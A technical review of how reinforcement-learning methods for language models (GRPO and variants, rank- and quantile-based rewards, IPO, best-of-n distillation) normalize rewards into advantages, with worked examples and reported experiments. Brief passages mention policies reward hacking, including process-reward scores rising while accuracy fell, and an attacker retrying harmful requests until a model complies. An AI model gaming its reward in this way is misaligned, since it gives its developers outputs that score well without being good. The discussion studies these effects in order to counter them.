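*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a "question-level difficulty bias", because it gives more weight to questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the mean. It also doesn't divide each response's loss by the response's length, because that division weakens the penalty per token on long wrong answers.

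Whether the difficulty weighting is a bias depends on the goal. It distorts the gradient of the average success rate, but it gives nearly the correct gradient for the average of arcsin √p. The case against dividing by length is simpler, since few developers would want to penalize a wrong answer less for being long.

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each method. Dr. GRPO kept responses from growing excessively long and made incorrect answers substantially shorter, while preserving reasoning performance. But it removes both divisions at once, and removing the length division alone would probably shorten incorrect answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

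With graded scores, Dr. GRPO's advantages depend on the scale again. In the group with one sample of each response, D's advantage is 3.75 if D scores 6 and 1.5 if D scores 3. The expected gradient is (G − 1)/G times the ordinary policy gradient, so averaging the gradient over many groups gives the same direction as expected-reward training.

#### When the magnitudes are real

In forecasting, normalization can distort a reward whose magnitudes carry reliable information. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to search for evidence and report probabilities for future events. Once the outcome is known, the Brier score penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it considers right.

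All forecasts in a group concern the same event, so they share one outcome. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, which usually differs between outcomes. Ye and colleagues prove that, in large groups, the update targets distorted probabilities, obtained by dividing each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

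Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster tightly around 80%. Small differences between forecasts change the Brier score about four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. The distorted target gives the event a weight of 0.8 and its failure a weight of 0.2/4 = 0.05, which gives a probability of about 94%. Normalization therefore pushes accurate forecasts toward overconfidence. Ye and colleagues note that with more than two outcomes, it can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

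The experiments fit this account. Dividing by the standard deviation worsened the model's probability scores, meaning it was worse at judging how likely outcomes were, but left the accuracy of its top-ranked outcome largely unchanged.

#### The case for the standard deviation

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way of choosing step sizes. For a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most proportional to its reward variance. When the policy nearly always or nearly never succeeds, this variance is small and the objective is almost flat, so it is safe to take the larger step that the division produces.

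In the experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all methods performed alike at first. By step 300, per-prompt normalization led mean subtraction by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. It also beat dividing by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the methods ranked in the same order in a single run on harder problems, but they did not clearly differ when the model could already solve most of the training set.

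Other comparisons are mixed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference between GRPO and four variants of it, including Dr. GRPO, after 80 training steps with a 1-billion-parameter model. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools with separate rewards for correctness and format. Removing the division by the standard deviation barely changed average accuracy (29.3%, against 30.2% for GRPO), but the share of correctly formatted outputs was 0%, compared with 76% for GRPO. *GDPO* attributes this to unstable training. Subtracting only the mean may follow the expected reward more faithfully, but it isn't always more reliable in training.

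### Batch-wide normalization

Hu and colleagues' REINFORCE++ divides advantages by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, often 1,024 responses or more. One version, which needs only one response per prompt, also subtracts the batch mean, so per-prompt offsets remain as noise. Another version first subtracts each group's mean, which removes the offsets, and then normalizes over the batch.

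Subtracting each group's mean score, then dividing by the standard deviation of the centered scores across the batch, preserves differences in scale between prompts. For example, a batch might contain scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for one prompt and 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for another. GRPO gives the best response to each prompt an advantage of 1.34, while batch-wide normalization gives them 1.89 and 0.19. Batch-wide normalization is appropriate if the reward model's gaps mean the same thing for every prompt, because it gives less weight to prompts whose responses are almost equally good, but GRPO is safer if the scale varies arbitrarily between prompts.

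The one comparison that used a Bradley–Terry reward model found no clear difference in quality. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model fitted to about 700,000 preference pairs. On a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt scored 46.7, and GRPO with four responses per prompt scored 46.8. GRPO diverged from the initial model much faster, which they take as a sign of reward hacking. But the methods also handle the KL penalty differently, so normalization may not be the cause.

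On right-or-wrong tasks, batch-wide normalization usually did better:

| Task | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 competition problems, accuracy in training | 95.0% | 71.0% |
| New competition problems, one attempt | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Logic puzzles, average | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| MATH-500, similar to the training problems | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average | 22.6 | 24.1 |

Training on only 30 problems is an extreme test that mainly shows GRPO can memorize a small dataset faster. The tool-use comparison used the version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts group means, and this version also uses a different form of KL penalty from GRPO. Hu and colleagues cite a more direct comparison from ScaleRL, a large study of reinforcement learning for language models, which found batch-wide normalization "slightly superior in both compute efficiency and final performance". Ge and colleagues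 found the opposite at a smaller scale, so neither choice is reliably better.

### Dividing by the mean reward

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the standard deviation in the denominator with the group's mean reward, which shifts weight from easy prompts to hard ones. If one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.125 = 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. If seven are correct, each of them gets an advantage of 0.14.

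The method, MaxRL, aims to maximize log p, as rejection sampling does. Its derivation uses the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

in which (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives p − 1, which has the same gradient as p, so ordinary reinforcement learning is a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. With N responses per prompt, the practical version of MaxRL follows the gradient of the first N − 1 terms. At a success rate of 1%, its weight is about 14 with 16 responses and 72 with 128, compared with 100 for log p. Drawing more responses therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise.

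On procedurally generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze outperformed mean subtraction with 128, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, MaxRL learned more slowly at first but overtook both other methods after about 30 passes through the data, an advantage that an 80-step comparison could easily miss.

The researchers also trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or outperformed GRPO on four benchmarks. The difference was largest when the models could make many attempts and a perfect checker picked out a correct one. In that setting, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same success rate. This fits the fact that MaxRL gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. The results are good evidence that the choice of h matters in practice, at least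 when finding one correct answer among many attempts is valuable.

MaxRL's theory assumes right-or-wrong rewards, and its formula doesn't carry over directly to Bradley–Terry scores. The formula divides by the mean reward, which requires a meaningful zero. Rewards from a checker have one, but scores learned from comparisons within a prompt don't. Adding 10 to scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 raises their mean from 1.5 to 11.5 and shrinks every advantage to about an eighth of its size. Subtracting 2 instead makes the mean negative, so the best response gets a negative advantage and the worst a positive one.

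## Advantages computed from ranks alone

Group normalization removes a constant and a scale factor from each prompt's scores, but with three or more responses the advantages still depend on how the scores are spaced. Replacing each score with its rank in the group removes this dependence. Researchers in evolutionary optimization used ranks this way years before anyone applied the idea to language models.

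### Ranks in evolutionary search

An evolution strategy draws candidate solutions from a probability distribution, measures the fitness of each one, and shifts the distribution toward the fitter candidates. In *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011), the shift follows

u₁∇log π(z₁) + u₂∇log π(z₂) + …,

where z₁ is the best candidate, z₂ the second best, and the weights u₁, u₂ and so on are fixed in advance. This is a policy gradient with rank-based weights in place of advantages, so no strictly increasing transformation of the fitness function can change the search.

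There was also a practical reason to use ranks: extreme fitness values distort the gradient and can make the search converge too early, as *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns. The paper's weights are zero for the worse half of the candidates and rise linearly to 1 for the best. A, B, C and D would get 0, 0, 0.33 and 1, whether D scored 3, 6 or 16. Rank-based weights worked best in its experiments, and *Natural Evolution Strategies* reports that their exact shape mattered little. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) still calls ranks a common choice and gives standardization, GRPO's formula, as the alternative.

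*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) gives a general form of the idea. It replaces a candidate's fitness with a function of its quantile under the current distribution, so the function being optimized changes at every step. A follow-up, *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012), measures progress by quantiles of fitness, such as the median, because the average depends on magnitudes that the search ignores.

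### Group Ordinal Policy Optimization

In February 2026, *GOPO* brought ranks to GRPO. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization keeps the rest of the algorithm and gives the response with rank ρ, where 1 is the best of G, the advantage

A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1)/(G − 1).

The best response gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others get evenly spaced values in between. For a group with one sample each of A, B, C and D, the two methods compare as follows.

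| Response | GOPO, D at 3 or 6 | GRPO, D at 3 | GRPO, D at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.00 | −1.34 | −0.99 |
| B | −0.67 | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| C | +0.67 | +0.45 | −0.11 |
| D | +2.00 | +1.34 | +1.65 |

When D scores 3, the scores are evenly spaced, and GOPO's advantages are 1.49 times GRPO's. When D scores 6, GRPO gives C a negative advantage, while GOPO's advantage for C stays positive.

If a response ranks above w of the others in its group and below l of them, the formula equals 2(w − l)/(G − 1). Its average over many groups is therefore twice the average advantage under GRPO with groups of two, whatever the group size. A larger group reduces noise under both GOPO and GRPO, but it changes the expected direction of the update only under GRPO.

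The drawback is that GOPO has no fixed objective. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) shows that with three possible rewards, the expected GRPO update for groups of two is not the gradient of any function of the response probabilities. GOPO's expected update is twice this one at every group size, so it cannot be such a gradient either. A response's rank depends on the current policy, so the target changes as the policy improves. Ranking against the fixed base policy avoids this.

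#### Experiments

*GOPO* reports tests on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, chatting and following precise instructions, and public reward models supplied the scores. GPT-5 compared GOPO and GRPO policies trained for the same number of steps, judging helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The majority of the five verdicts decided the winner.

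Most of the reported win rates for GOPO lie between 50% and 60%. Averaged over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, they are:

| Model size | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 55% | 51% |
| 4 billion | 53% | 53% |
| 8 billion | 57% | 53% |

GOPO also had higher average reward throughout training, on training and validation prompts. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps, and the judge rated that earlier checkpoint about equal to the final GRPO policy, with win rates of 50% to 53%. On the instruction-following benchmark, where a program checks the answers, GOPO scored higher at earlier checkpoints.

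GOPO's lead in average reward is notable because it discards the magnitudes that determine an average. The results are mixed on whether GOPO improves final quality or only speeds up training. For summaries by the 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 56% of comparisons over the first 40% of training but only 50% over the last three checkpoints. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it still won 56% at the end.

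### Larger steps as a rival explanation

GRPO's advantages always have a mean square of 1 within a group, unless all scores are equal. GOPO's have a mean square of

4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)),

which is 2.22 for groups of 4, 1.71 for groups of 8 and close to 1.33 for very large groups. In the experiments, GOPO's advantages were therefore typically √1.71 ≈ 1.31 times as large as GRPO's. Part of GOPO's lead may come from this factor, which has nothing to do with ranks.

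*GOPO* derives the formula and links it to faster growth of the KL divergence during training, which its summarization measurements also show. It treats the larger gradients as part of how the method works, but a developer could get them from GRPO just by raising the learning rate.

The optimizer affects how much the factor matters. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size, which would cancel most of a uniform increase in the advantages. The KL penalty would still have less influence relative to the reward, because its gradient doesn't grow with the advantages. Making all advantages 1.31 times as large shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as lowering β by 24%.

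If progress were proportional to step size, GOPO would need about 76% of GRPO's steps to get equally far. It reportedly needs about half, which suggests that ranks also contribute something. But progress in training is seldom proportional to step size, and GRPO's validation reward may have been nearly flat by the end.

A better test would equalize the size of the advantages. At G = 8, that means running GOPO with advantages from −1.53 to 1.53, or multiplying GRPO's by 1.31. Ideally, it would also tune the learning rate and β separately for each method and compare the methods at equal KL divergence instead of equal steps. *GOPO* reports no such run. *Natural Evolution Strategies* required the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1 to keep their scale separate from the learning rate. *RankBuffer* (2026), a later method for open-ended writing tasks, spaces its rank rewards evenly from −1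 to 1 and then applies GRPO's normalization, which brings the advantages back to roughly their usual size.

### Near ties and noisy graders

Ranks limit the harm from an inflated score, but they exaggerate small differences. Suppose four responses score 0, 5, 5.01 and 10. GRPO gives the middle two almost the same advantage, with a difference of 0.003. GOPO gives them −0.67 and +0.67, although a gap of 0.01 implies almost no preference between them. (When all the scores in a group are close, GRPO stretches the differences as well.)

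*GOPO* presents this as a benefit because it amplifies "small but reliable ordinal differences". The benefit depends on whether small differences are in fact reliable. If a grader's errors are random and independent, it ranks near ties either way about equally often, which adds noise to the updates but no systematic bias. A trained reward model is deterministic and may favor the same trivial feature, such as an extra heading, in thousands of groups. Those errors don't average out, and GOPO gives each the same weight as a real difference between adjacently ranked responses.

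Language models can be very inconsistent graders. Patel and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter model grade eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts from 1 to 10, and repeated every grade 16 times. They measured agreement between the repetitions with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the ranking is the same every time and 0 if there is no agreement. The median was 0.61. For some responses, the standard deviation of the grades reached about 4.5, so the same text might get a 2 once and a 10 another time. Some disagreement is inevitable because eight answers by one model to one prompt are often about equally good, but GOPO would use the ranks of just such answers.

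Language models may rank candidates more accurately when they grade them together. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *GRRM* that models grading translations one at a time often gave several of them the same top mark despite clear differences in quality. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw all the candidates together, its average accuracy at ranking pairs rose from 56% to 70%. On a set of difficult idioms and slang, it rose from 51% to 89%. Every pair in that set contained an expert translation and a machine translation, so a tie always counted as an error, and part of the gain comes from breaking ties.

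Yang and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter graders. The one given the whole group averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 49% for one that generated reasoning about each translation separately. A Bradley–Terry reward model, which also scores responses separately but rarely produces ties, achieved 62%. On ordinary translations, comparing candidates side by side improves little on a conventional reward model. Most of the benefit was on the difficult set, where the accuracies were 74% and 59%.

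### Splitting grades into thresholds

Patel and colleagues' own method, ODRPO, uses ordinal information differently. It converts a grade from 1 to 10 into a series of zeros and ones that show whether the grade is at least 2, at least 3, and so on. It computes GRPO advantages separately for each threshold, then adds them up.

Despite the word "ordinal" in its name, the method is cardinal. A response that is four grades ahead of the next one passes four extra thresholds and gets credit for each. Suppose A, B and C get grades of 1, 2 and 3:

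| Response | Summed advantage, D graded 7 | Summed advantage, D graded 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −5.0 | −3.3 |
| B | −2.7 | −1.0 |
| C | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| D | +8.5 | +3.3 |

In this example, splitting the grade into thresholds does not limit an outlier's effect. As under GRPO, the size of D's lead determines whether C goes up or down. When rescaled to a mean square of 1, the advantages for a D graded 7 differ from GRPO's by at most about 0.03.

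Patel and colleagues add weights emphasizing thresholds that about half the group passes. A second factor in the weights favors higher grades. Without it, a threshold that only one of eight responses passes gets about half the weight of a threshold that four pass.

The decomposition also gives ODRPO an objective to maximize when groups are large and there are no extra weights: the sum over thresholds of arcsin √P, where P is the probability of reaching the threshold. This extends Davis and Recht's result for right-or-wrong rewards to rewards with several grades. The practical version is not guaranteed to maximize this objective, because it normalizes advantages over the whole batch.

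The improvements were modest. On average across tests of factual grounding, chat and instruction following, the better-performing weighted version scored 48.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 46.9% for GRPO, and 44.9% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 44.2%. The version without weights scored 47.8% with the larger model, so the weights added little.

ODRPO can also build on MaxRL, the method that divides by the mean reward. This combination raised the 7-billion-parameter model's chat win rate from MaxRL's 53.2% to 57.2%. Grading every response 16 times and taking the most common grade raised MaxRL's win rate only to 54.6%. But plain GRPO reached 56.9% with a single grade per response, so MaxRL is a weak baseline here, probably because grades from 1 to 10 lack the meaningful zero that its formula requires.

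### Pairwise methods that keep magnitudes

Comparing responses in pairs doesn't by itself make a method ordinal. In Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LamPO*, the advantage of response i is the average over the other responses j of

(rᵢ − rⱼ) σ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ),

where s is the log-probability of the whole response under the policy and τ is a temperature, normally 1.5. Yuan and colleagues argue that pairwise gaps preserve information that GRPO loses by comparing each response only with the group's mean. Without the σ factor, however, the average gap is just G/(G − 1) times the response's distance from the mean. The pairwise form adds nothing, and everything new comes from the weights.

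The weights depend on which response the policy assigns a higher probability. Suppose a correct response is about 400 times less probable than a wrong one, a log-probability difference of 6. The correct response then gets credit for only 2% of the reward gap, while the wrong one is penalized for 98% of it. LamPO therefore strongly penalizes high-probability wrong responses but does little to reinforce rare correct ones, roughly the opposite of MaxRL's emphasis.

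Across three small models, LamPO's average score on four mathematics and science benchmarks was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points higher than GRPO's. LamPO also used an extra reward for overlap with reference solutions. Without that reward, the smallest model still scored 45.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 42.1% under GRPO, but on the easier MATH-500 both methods scored about 89%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward gaps may amplify errors when the reward model is noisy or subjective.

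*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) also starts from pairs but replaces the reward model. Its preference model represents each response as a point in several two-dimensional planes and computes a separate comparison score in each plane. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these can represent circular preferences. For each plane, the method averages a response's scores against the rest of the group and standardizes the averages as GRPO does. It then adds up the results across planes, with weights that depend on the prompt. Standardizing removes the scale of each plane's scores but keeps their relative spacing, so this method is cardinal too.

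Llama 3 8B trained this way had a win rate of 56.5% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that corrects for answer length, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Pairwise comparison explains little of that difference, since the method reached only 44.2% with one plane, 51.9% with two and 56.5% with three. Standardizing all planes together instead of separately lowered the result to 52.3% and made answers about 30% longer. Keeping several aspects of quality separate and preventing any one from dominating through its scale helped most. Another 3.7 points came from a controller that shifts weight away from a plane whose share of the variance grows during training.

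### Ranks combined with a verifier

Ranks make it simple to combine rewards that have no common scale. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) orders responses first by whether an automatic check finds the answer correct, and then by the score of a process reward model, which rates the steps of the reasoning. It converts the ranks to advantages with GOPO's formula, except that exact ties share their average rank.

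If B and C are correct and A and D are wrong, the order is C, B, D, A, and the advantages are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. D's high score can't lift it above a correct response. However, the difference in advantage between a correct response and an incorrect neighbor is no larger than that between two correct neighbors. If every response to a prompt is correct, the process reward model alone determines the update.

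Pronesti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with groups of 8, and tested it on seven benchmarks:

| Method | Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Correctness | 37.4% |
| GOPO | Correctness | 36.0% |
| GRPO | Process score | 36.4% |
| GOPO | Process score | 37.1% |
| GRPO | Equal weights | 37.5% |
| GRPO | 80% correctness, 20% process score | 39.5% |
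| GDPO | Both, normalized separately | 37.6% |
| G3PO | Correctness first, then process score | 42.1% |

With the process score alone, GOPO beat GRPO by less than a point. With correctness alone, it did worse, probably because its formula doesn't account for ties and most responses are tied.

Pronesti and colleagues attribute G3PO's 2.6-point lead over GRPO to the strict priority of correctness, but their comparison suggests that it comes mostly from how the methods turn rankings into advantages. If process scores lie between 0 and 1, a reward that is 80% correctness places every correct response above every incorrect one, and orders the responses within each of those two sets by process score. GRPO with that reward therefore uses essentially the same ranking as G3PO, which makes this a more direct test of ranks against magnitudes than the original GOPO experiments.

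G3PO's lead has the same confound, since its advantages are also larger than GRPO's unless there are many ties. But G3PO ended training with a KL divergence of 0.016, compared with 0.018 for GRPO trained on correctness alone and 0.024 for GOPO, so its lead doesn't seem to come from moving further from the initial model. Its gradients were slightly larger than GRPO's on a typical step but had no extreme spikes. All the mathematics results come from a single random seed.

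On multiple-choice medical questions, G3PO averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for GRPO trained on correctness. On judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, G3PO scored 59.5% and GRPO scored 57.7%. G3PO also had the process scores in both cases, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about the effect of using ranks.

Tripling the length of mathematics training revealed a weakness in the process reward model, whose scores rose while accuracy fell. Under GRPO with equal weights, the average process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91, responses became 2.4 times as long, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Under G3PO, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.77, responses became 1.9 times as long, and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. G3PO is more vulnerable than equal-weight GRPO to errors in the automatic check, because a correct answer that the check wrongly rejects ranks below every accepted answer, however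 good its reasoning.

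## Quantile rewards and win rates

Ranking responses against the base policy, instead of against each other as in GOPO, gives a target that stays fixed during training. The quantile reward of a response is the share of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting half:

q(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) < r(x, y)) + ½ P(r(x, y′) = r(x, y)),

where y′ is a random response from the base policy. A, B, C and D have quantile rewards of 0.20, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95. D falls short of 1 because a tenth of the base policy's responses are also D.

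Both terms depend only on whether one score is below or equal to another. A strictly increasing transformation of a prompt's scores preserves these comparisons, so it changes neither the quantile reward nor the best-of-n probabilities. D's quantile reward, for example, is 0.95 whether D scores 3, 6 or 16.

If scores are continuous, quantile rewards under the base policy are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For any u between 0 and 1, there is a score t such that a base-policy response scores at most t with probability u. Apart from cases with probability zero, a response's quantile reward is at most u exactly when its score is at most t, so the quantile reward is at most u with probability u.

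Quantile rewards have the same spread on every prompt, whether the responses range from dangerous to excellent or barely differ in quality. The difference between two responses' rewards measures how much of the base policy's output ranks between them, not how much better one response is.

### Estimating the quantile

A developer can estimate a response's reward quantile by sampling K responses to the same prompt from the base policy and calculating the fraction it outscores. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) use K = 100. They prove that, with 95% probability, every estimate for a prompt is then within 0.14 of the true quantile. Typical errors are smaller, about 0.05 near the median and 0.01 near the 99th percentile.

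Even small errors matter near the top, because all responses that beat every sample get the same estimate. With K = 100, a response at the 99.5th percentile beats every sample 61% of the time, and one at the 99.9th percentile does so 90% of the time. These errors matter more when the target policy is more selective. Best-of-n weights a response at quantile u in proportion to uⁿ⁻¹, so a response at 0.99 gets 93% of the maximum weight for n = 8 but only 37% for n = 100.

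### Choosing a function of the quantile

The KL-regularized objective averages rewards, so it needs numbers and not just an order. The quantile reward is one possible choice, but any increasing function f of it would preserve the order equally well. Each choice of f gives an ordinal method, because the original score gaps have no influence on q. But the optimal policy,

π₀(y | x) exp(f(q(x, y))/β)/Z(x),

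depends on f. A developer who discards the reward model's magnitudes therefore still has to decide, for example, how much a rise from the 50th to the 60th percentile is worth compared with a rise from the 90th to the 95th.

With f(q) = q, the average reward is the probability that a response from the policy outscores one from the base policy, which is the win rate. The optimal policy then has the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive that win rate for continuous scores. Their formula simplifies to

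1/(1 − exp(−1/β)) − β,

or 90.0% for β = 0.1.

The logarithm gives best-of-n, whose density for continuous scores can be written as

nuⁿ⁻¹ = n exp((n − 1) log u).

If the reward is a function f(u) of the quantile u, the optimal policy under the KL-regularized objective gives u the density exp(f(u)/β)/Z. Best-of-n sampling gives it the density nuⁿ⁻¹. The two are equal if f(u) = β(n − 1) log u, which makes Z the integral of uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, or 1/n. Best-of-n is therefore the optimum for the reward log u with β = 1/(n − 1). Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) also show this in *BOND* and add a correction for discrete responses.

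With that correction, one can work out which rewards would make the KL-regularized objective reproduce best-of-4 in the example:

| Response | Score, D at 6 | Quantile reward | Reward that reproduces best-of-4 (β = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| B | 1 | 0.55 | −0.11 |
| C | 2 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| D | 6 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

The largest gap in the reward model's scores is between C and D. In the last column, the largest gap is between A and B, almost five times the gap between C and D. Best-of-n is equivalent to using the values in the last column, even though it doesn't use the magnitudes of the reward model's scores.

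The identity and the logarithm lead to nearly the same win rate at a given divergence. Gui and colleagues find that best-of-n always comes within 1 percentage point of the optimum, with the largest difference at n = 2, where it wins 66.7% of comparisons instead of 67.6%. The two functions differ more in how they treat bad responses:

| | Identity, β = 0.1 | Best-of-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 90.0% | 90.0% |
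| KL divergence | 1.303 | 1.308 |
| Chance of a response from the base policy's best tenth | 63% | 61% |
| Chance of one from its worst half | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Chance of one from its worst tenth | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in a billion |

Sessa and colleagues likewise note that the logarithm mainly discourages bad responses, because it falls steeply toward zero.

#### Is the win rate the right goal?

Gui and colleagues argue that comparisons determine a reward only up to an increasing transformation, so its average is not a well-defined goal. This is slightly too strong, because Bradley–Terry data contain some information about the gaps between rewards. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue more cautiously in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They question whether a true numerical reward exists when nobody observes one, and they measure a reward model's error by how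 often it misorders two responses from the base policy. Under this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible guarantee on the win rate. They also show that a low rate of misordering doesn't guarantee a high average reward.

The main objection to win rates is that they ignore the size of wins and losses. A policy can have a 90% win rate against the base policy even if its wins are slight and it gives dangerous advice the other 10% of the time. Gui and colleagues accept that the win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale.

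### ΨPO and near-certain preferences

The quantile reward counts the higher-scoring response as the certain winner. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start instead from the probability that a person prefers one response to another. Their framework, ΨPO, maximizes the average of

Ψ(P(y preferred to y′ | x))

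minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. Here y comes from the policy in training, y′ comes from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is any function that never decreases.

If Ψ is the logit, log[p/(1 − p)], and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ equals r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(x, y) minus a term that depends only on the prompt, which does not affect the optimum. ΨPO therefore has the same solution as the ordinary KL-regularized objective and DPO.

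Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object that the logit gives too much weight to nearly certain preferences. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the logit, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. If people always prefer one response to another, the logit is infinite, and the optimal policy never gives the losing response, however large the KL penalty coefficient β is.

Small samples make this problem common. A response that people prefer 80% of the time has a 51% chance of winning all three comparisons if it is compared three times. With only one comparison per pair, every observed preference is 0% or 100%. In a simulation with three responses and one comparison per pair, DPO converged on the top response at every value of β tested.

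Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses and people always prefer the first. Against a random opponent, the first wins 75% of the time and the second 25%, so the optimal probability of the first is σ(0.5/β). That is 62% for β = 1 and 99% for β = 0.1, whereas DPO gives 100% in both cases. To train on a dataset of comparisons, IPO minimizes the average of

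(log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] − 1/(2β))²,

where y₁ is the preferred response. Each recorded preference therefore has a finite target. With β = 0.1, the target is a difference of 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 148.

The argument is stronger against DPO than against training with a separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that reward models in practice underfit near-certain preferences and produce finite reward gaps, which indirectly keeps the policy closer to the base policy.

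They also report an example with four responses in which DPO favors one that wins a single matchup 99% of the time, while IPO favors one that wins all its matchups 75% of the time. This example is less convincing because, if all pairs are compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, so DPO's exact optimum would favor the same response as IPO. The difference probably comes from the sampled data or the training run.

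IPO limits the influence of score magnitudes but doesn't remove it. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and opponents come from the base policy, D's average preference probability is 0.94 with a score of 6 and 0.84 with a score of 3. D leads C by 0.27 in the first case and 0.14 in the second, while its lead in quantile reward is 0.15 in both. IPO's reward equals the quantile reward only if people always prefer the higher-scoring response.

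Quantile rewards also depend on the choice of opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) emphasizes that, in IPO, the policy that supplies the comparisons and the policy in the KL penalty have separate effects. The same is true of quantiles. If the opponents in the example came from best-of-4 instead of the base policy, D's lead over C would grow from 0.15 to 0.38, and B's lead over A would shrink from 0.35 to 0.12. Stronger opponents therefore widen the gaps at the top of the scale, even though the scores stay the same.

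### Distilling best-of-n

Best-of-n takes n times as much computation as generating a single response. Best-of-n distillation trains a policy to imitate the output distribution of best-of-n, so that the policy needs to generate only one response.

Gui and colleagues generate eight responses to each prompt and train on the best and the worst. Their method, BoNBoN, imitates the best response and also applies IPO's squared loss to the pair. The logarithmic reward determines the right target for this loss. Under best-of-n, the average difference between the two log-ratios is

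(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

or 18.2 for n = 8, whatever the scores. In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, BoNBoN achieved high win rates with little change in response length, while DPO and IPO nearly doubled the length at comparable win rates. An existing reward model served as the ground truth in these experiments, so they show how well the method imitates best-of-8 but not whether people prefer the results.

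BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, combines imitation of the best sample with a policy gradient on the estimated log quantile. Its practical version repeatedly distills best-of-2 from a slowly moving average of the policy, so it doesn't need a large n fixed in advance. With only two comparison samples, the estimated quantile is too noisy to take its logarithm, so a response instead gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both samples and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both with probability 1/4, so its average reward is −log 2, the logarithm of its quantile. On Gemma 7B, this version achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than ordinary policy gradients with any of four values of β. Google used it to train its open Gemma 1.1 models.

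### Matching the function to later selection

A high win rate for single responses isn't necessarily the right goal if the developer will apply best-of-n to the trained policy. Best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring of n responses, so a policy that is occasionally excellent can do better than one that is reliably good. For safety, the worst response matters more, because an attacker may retry a harmful request until the model complies. Balashankar and colleagues model this as worst-of-n, which returns the lowest-scoring of n responses.

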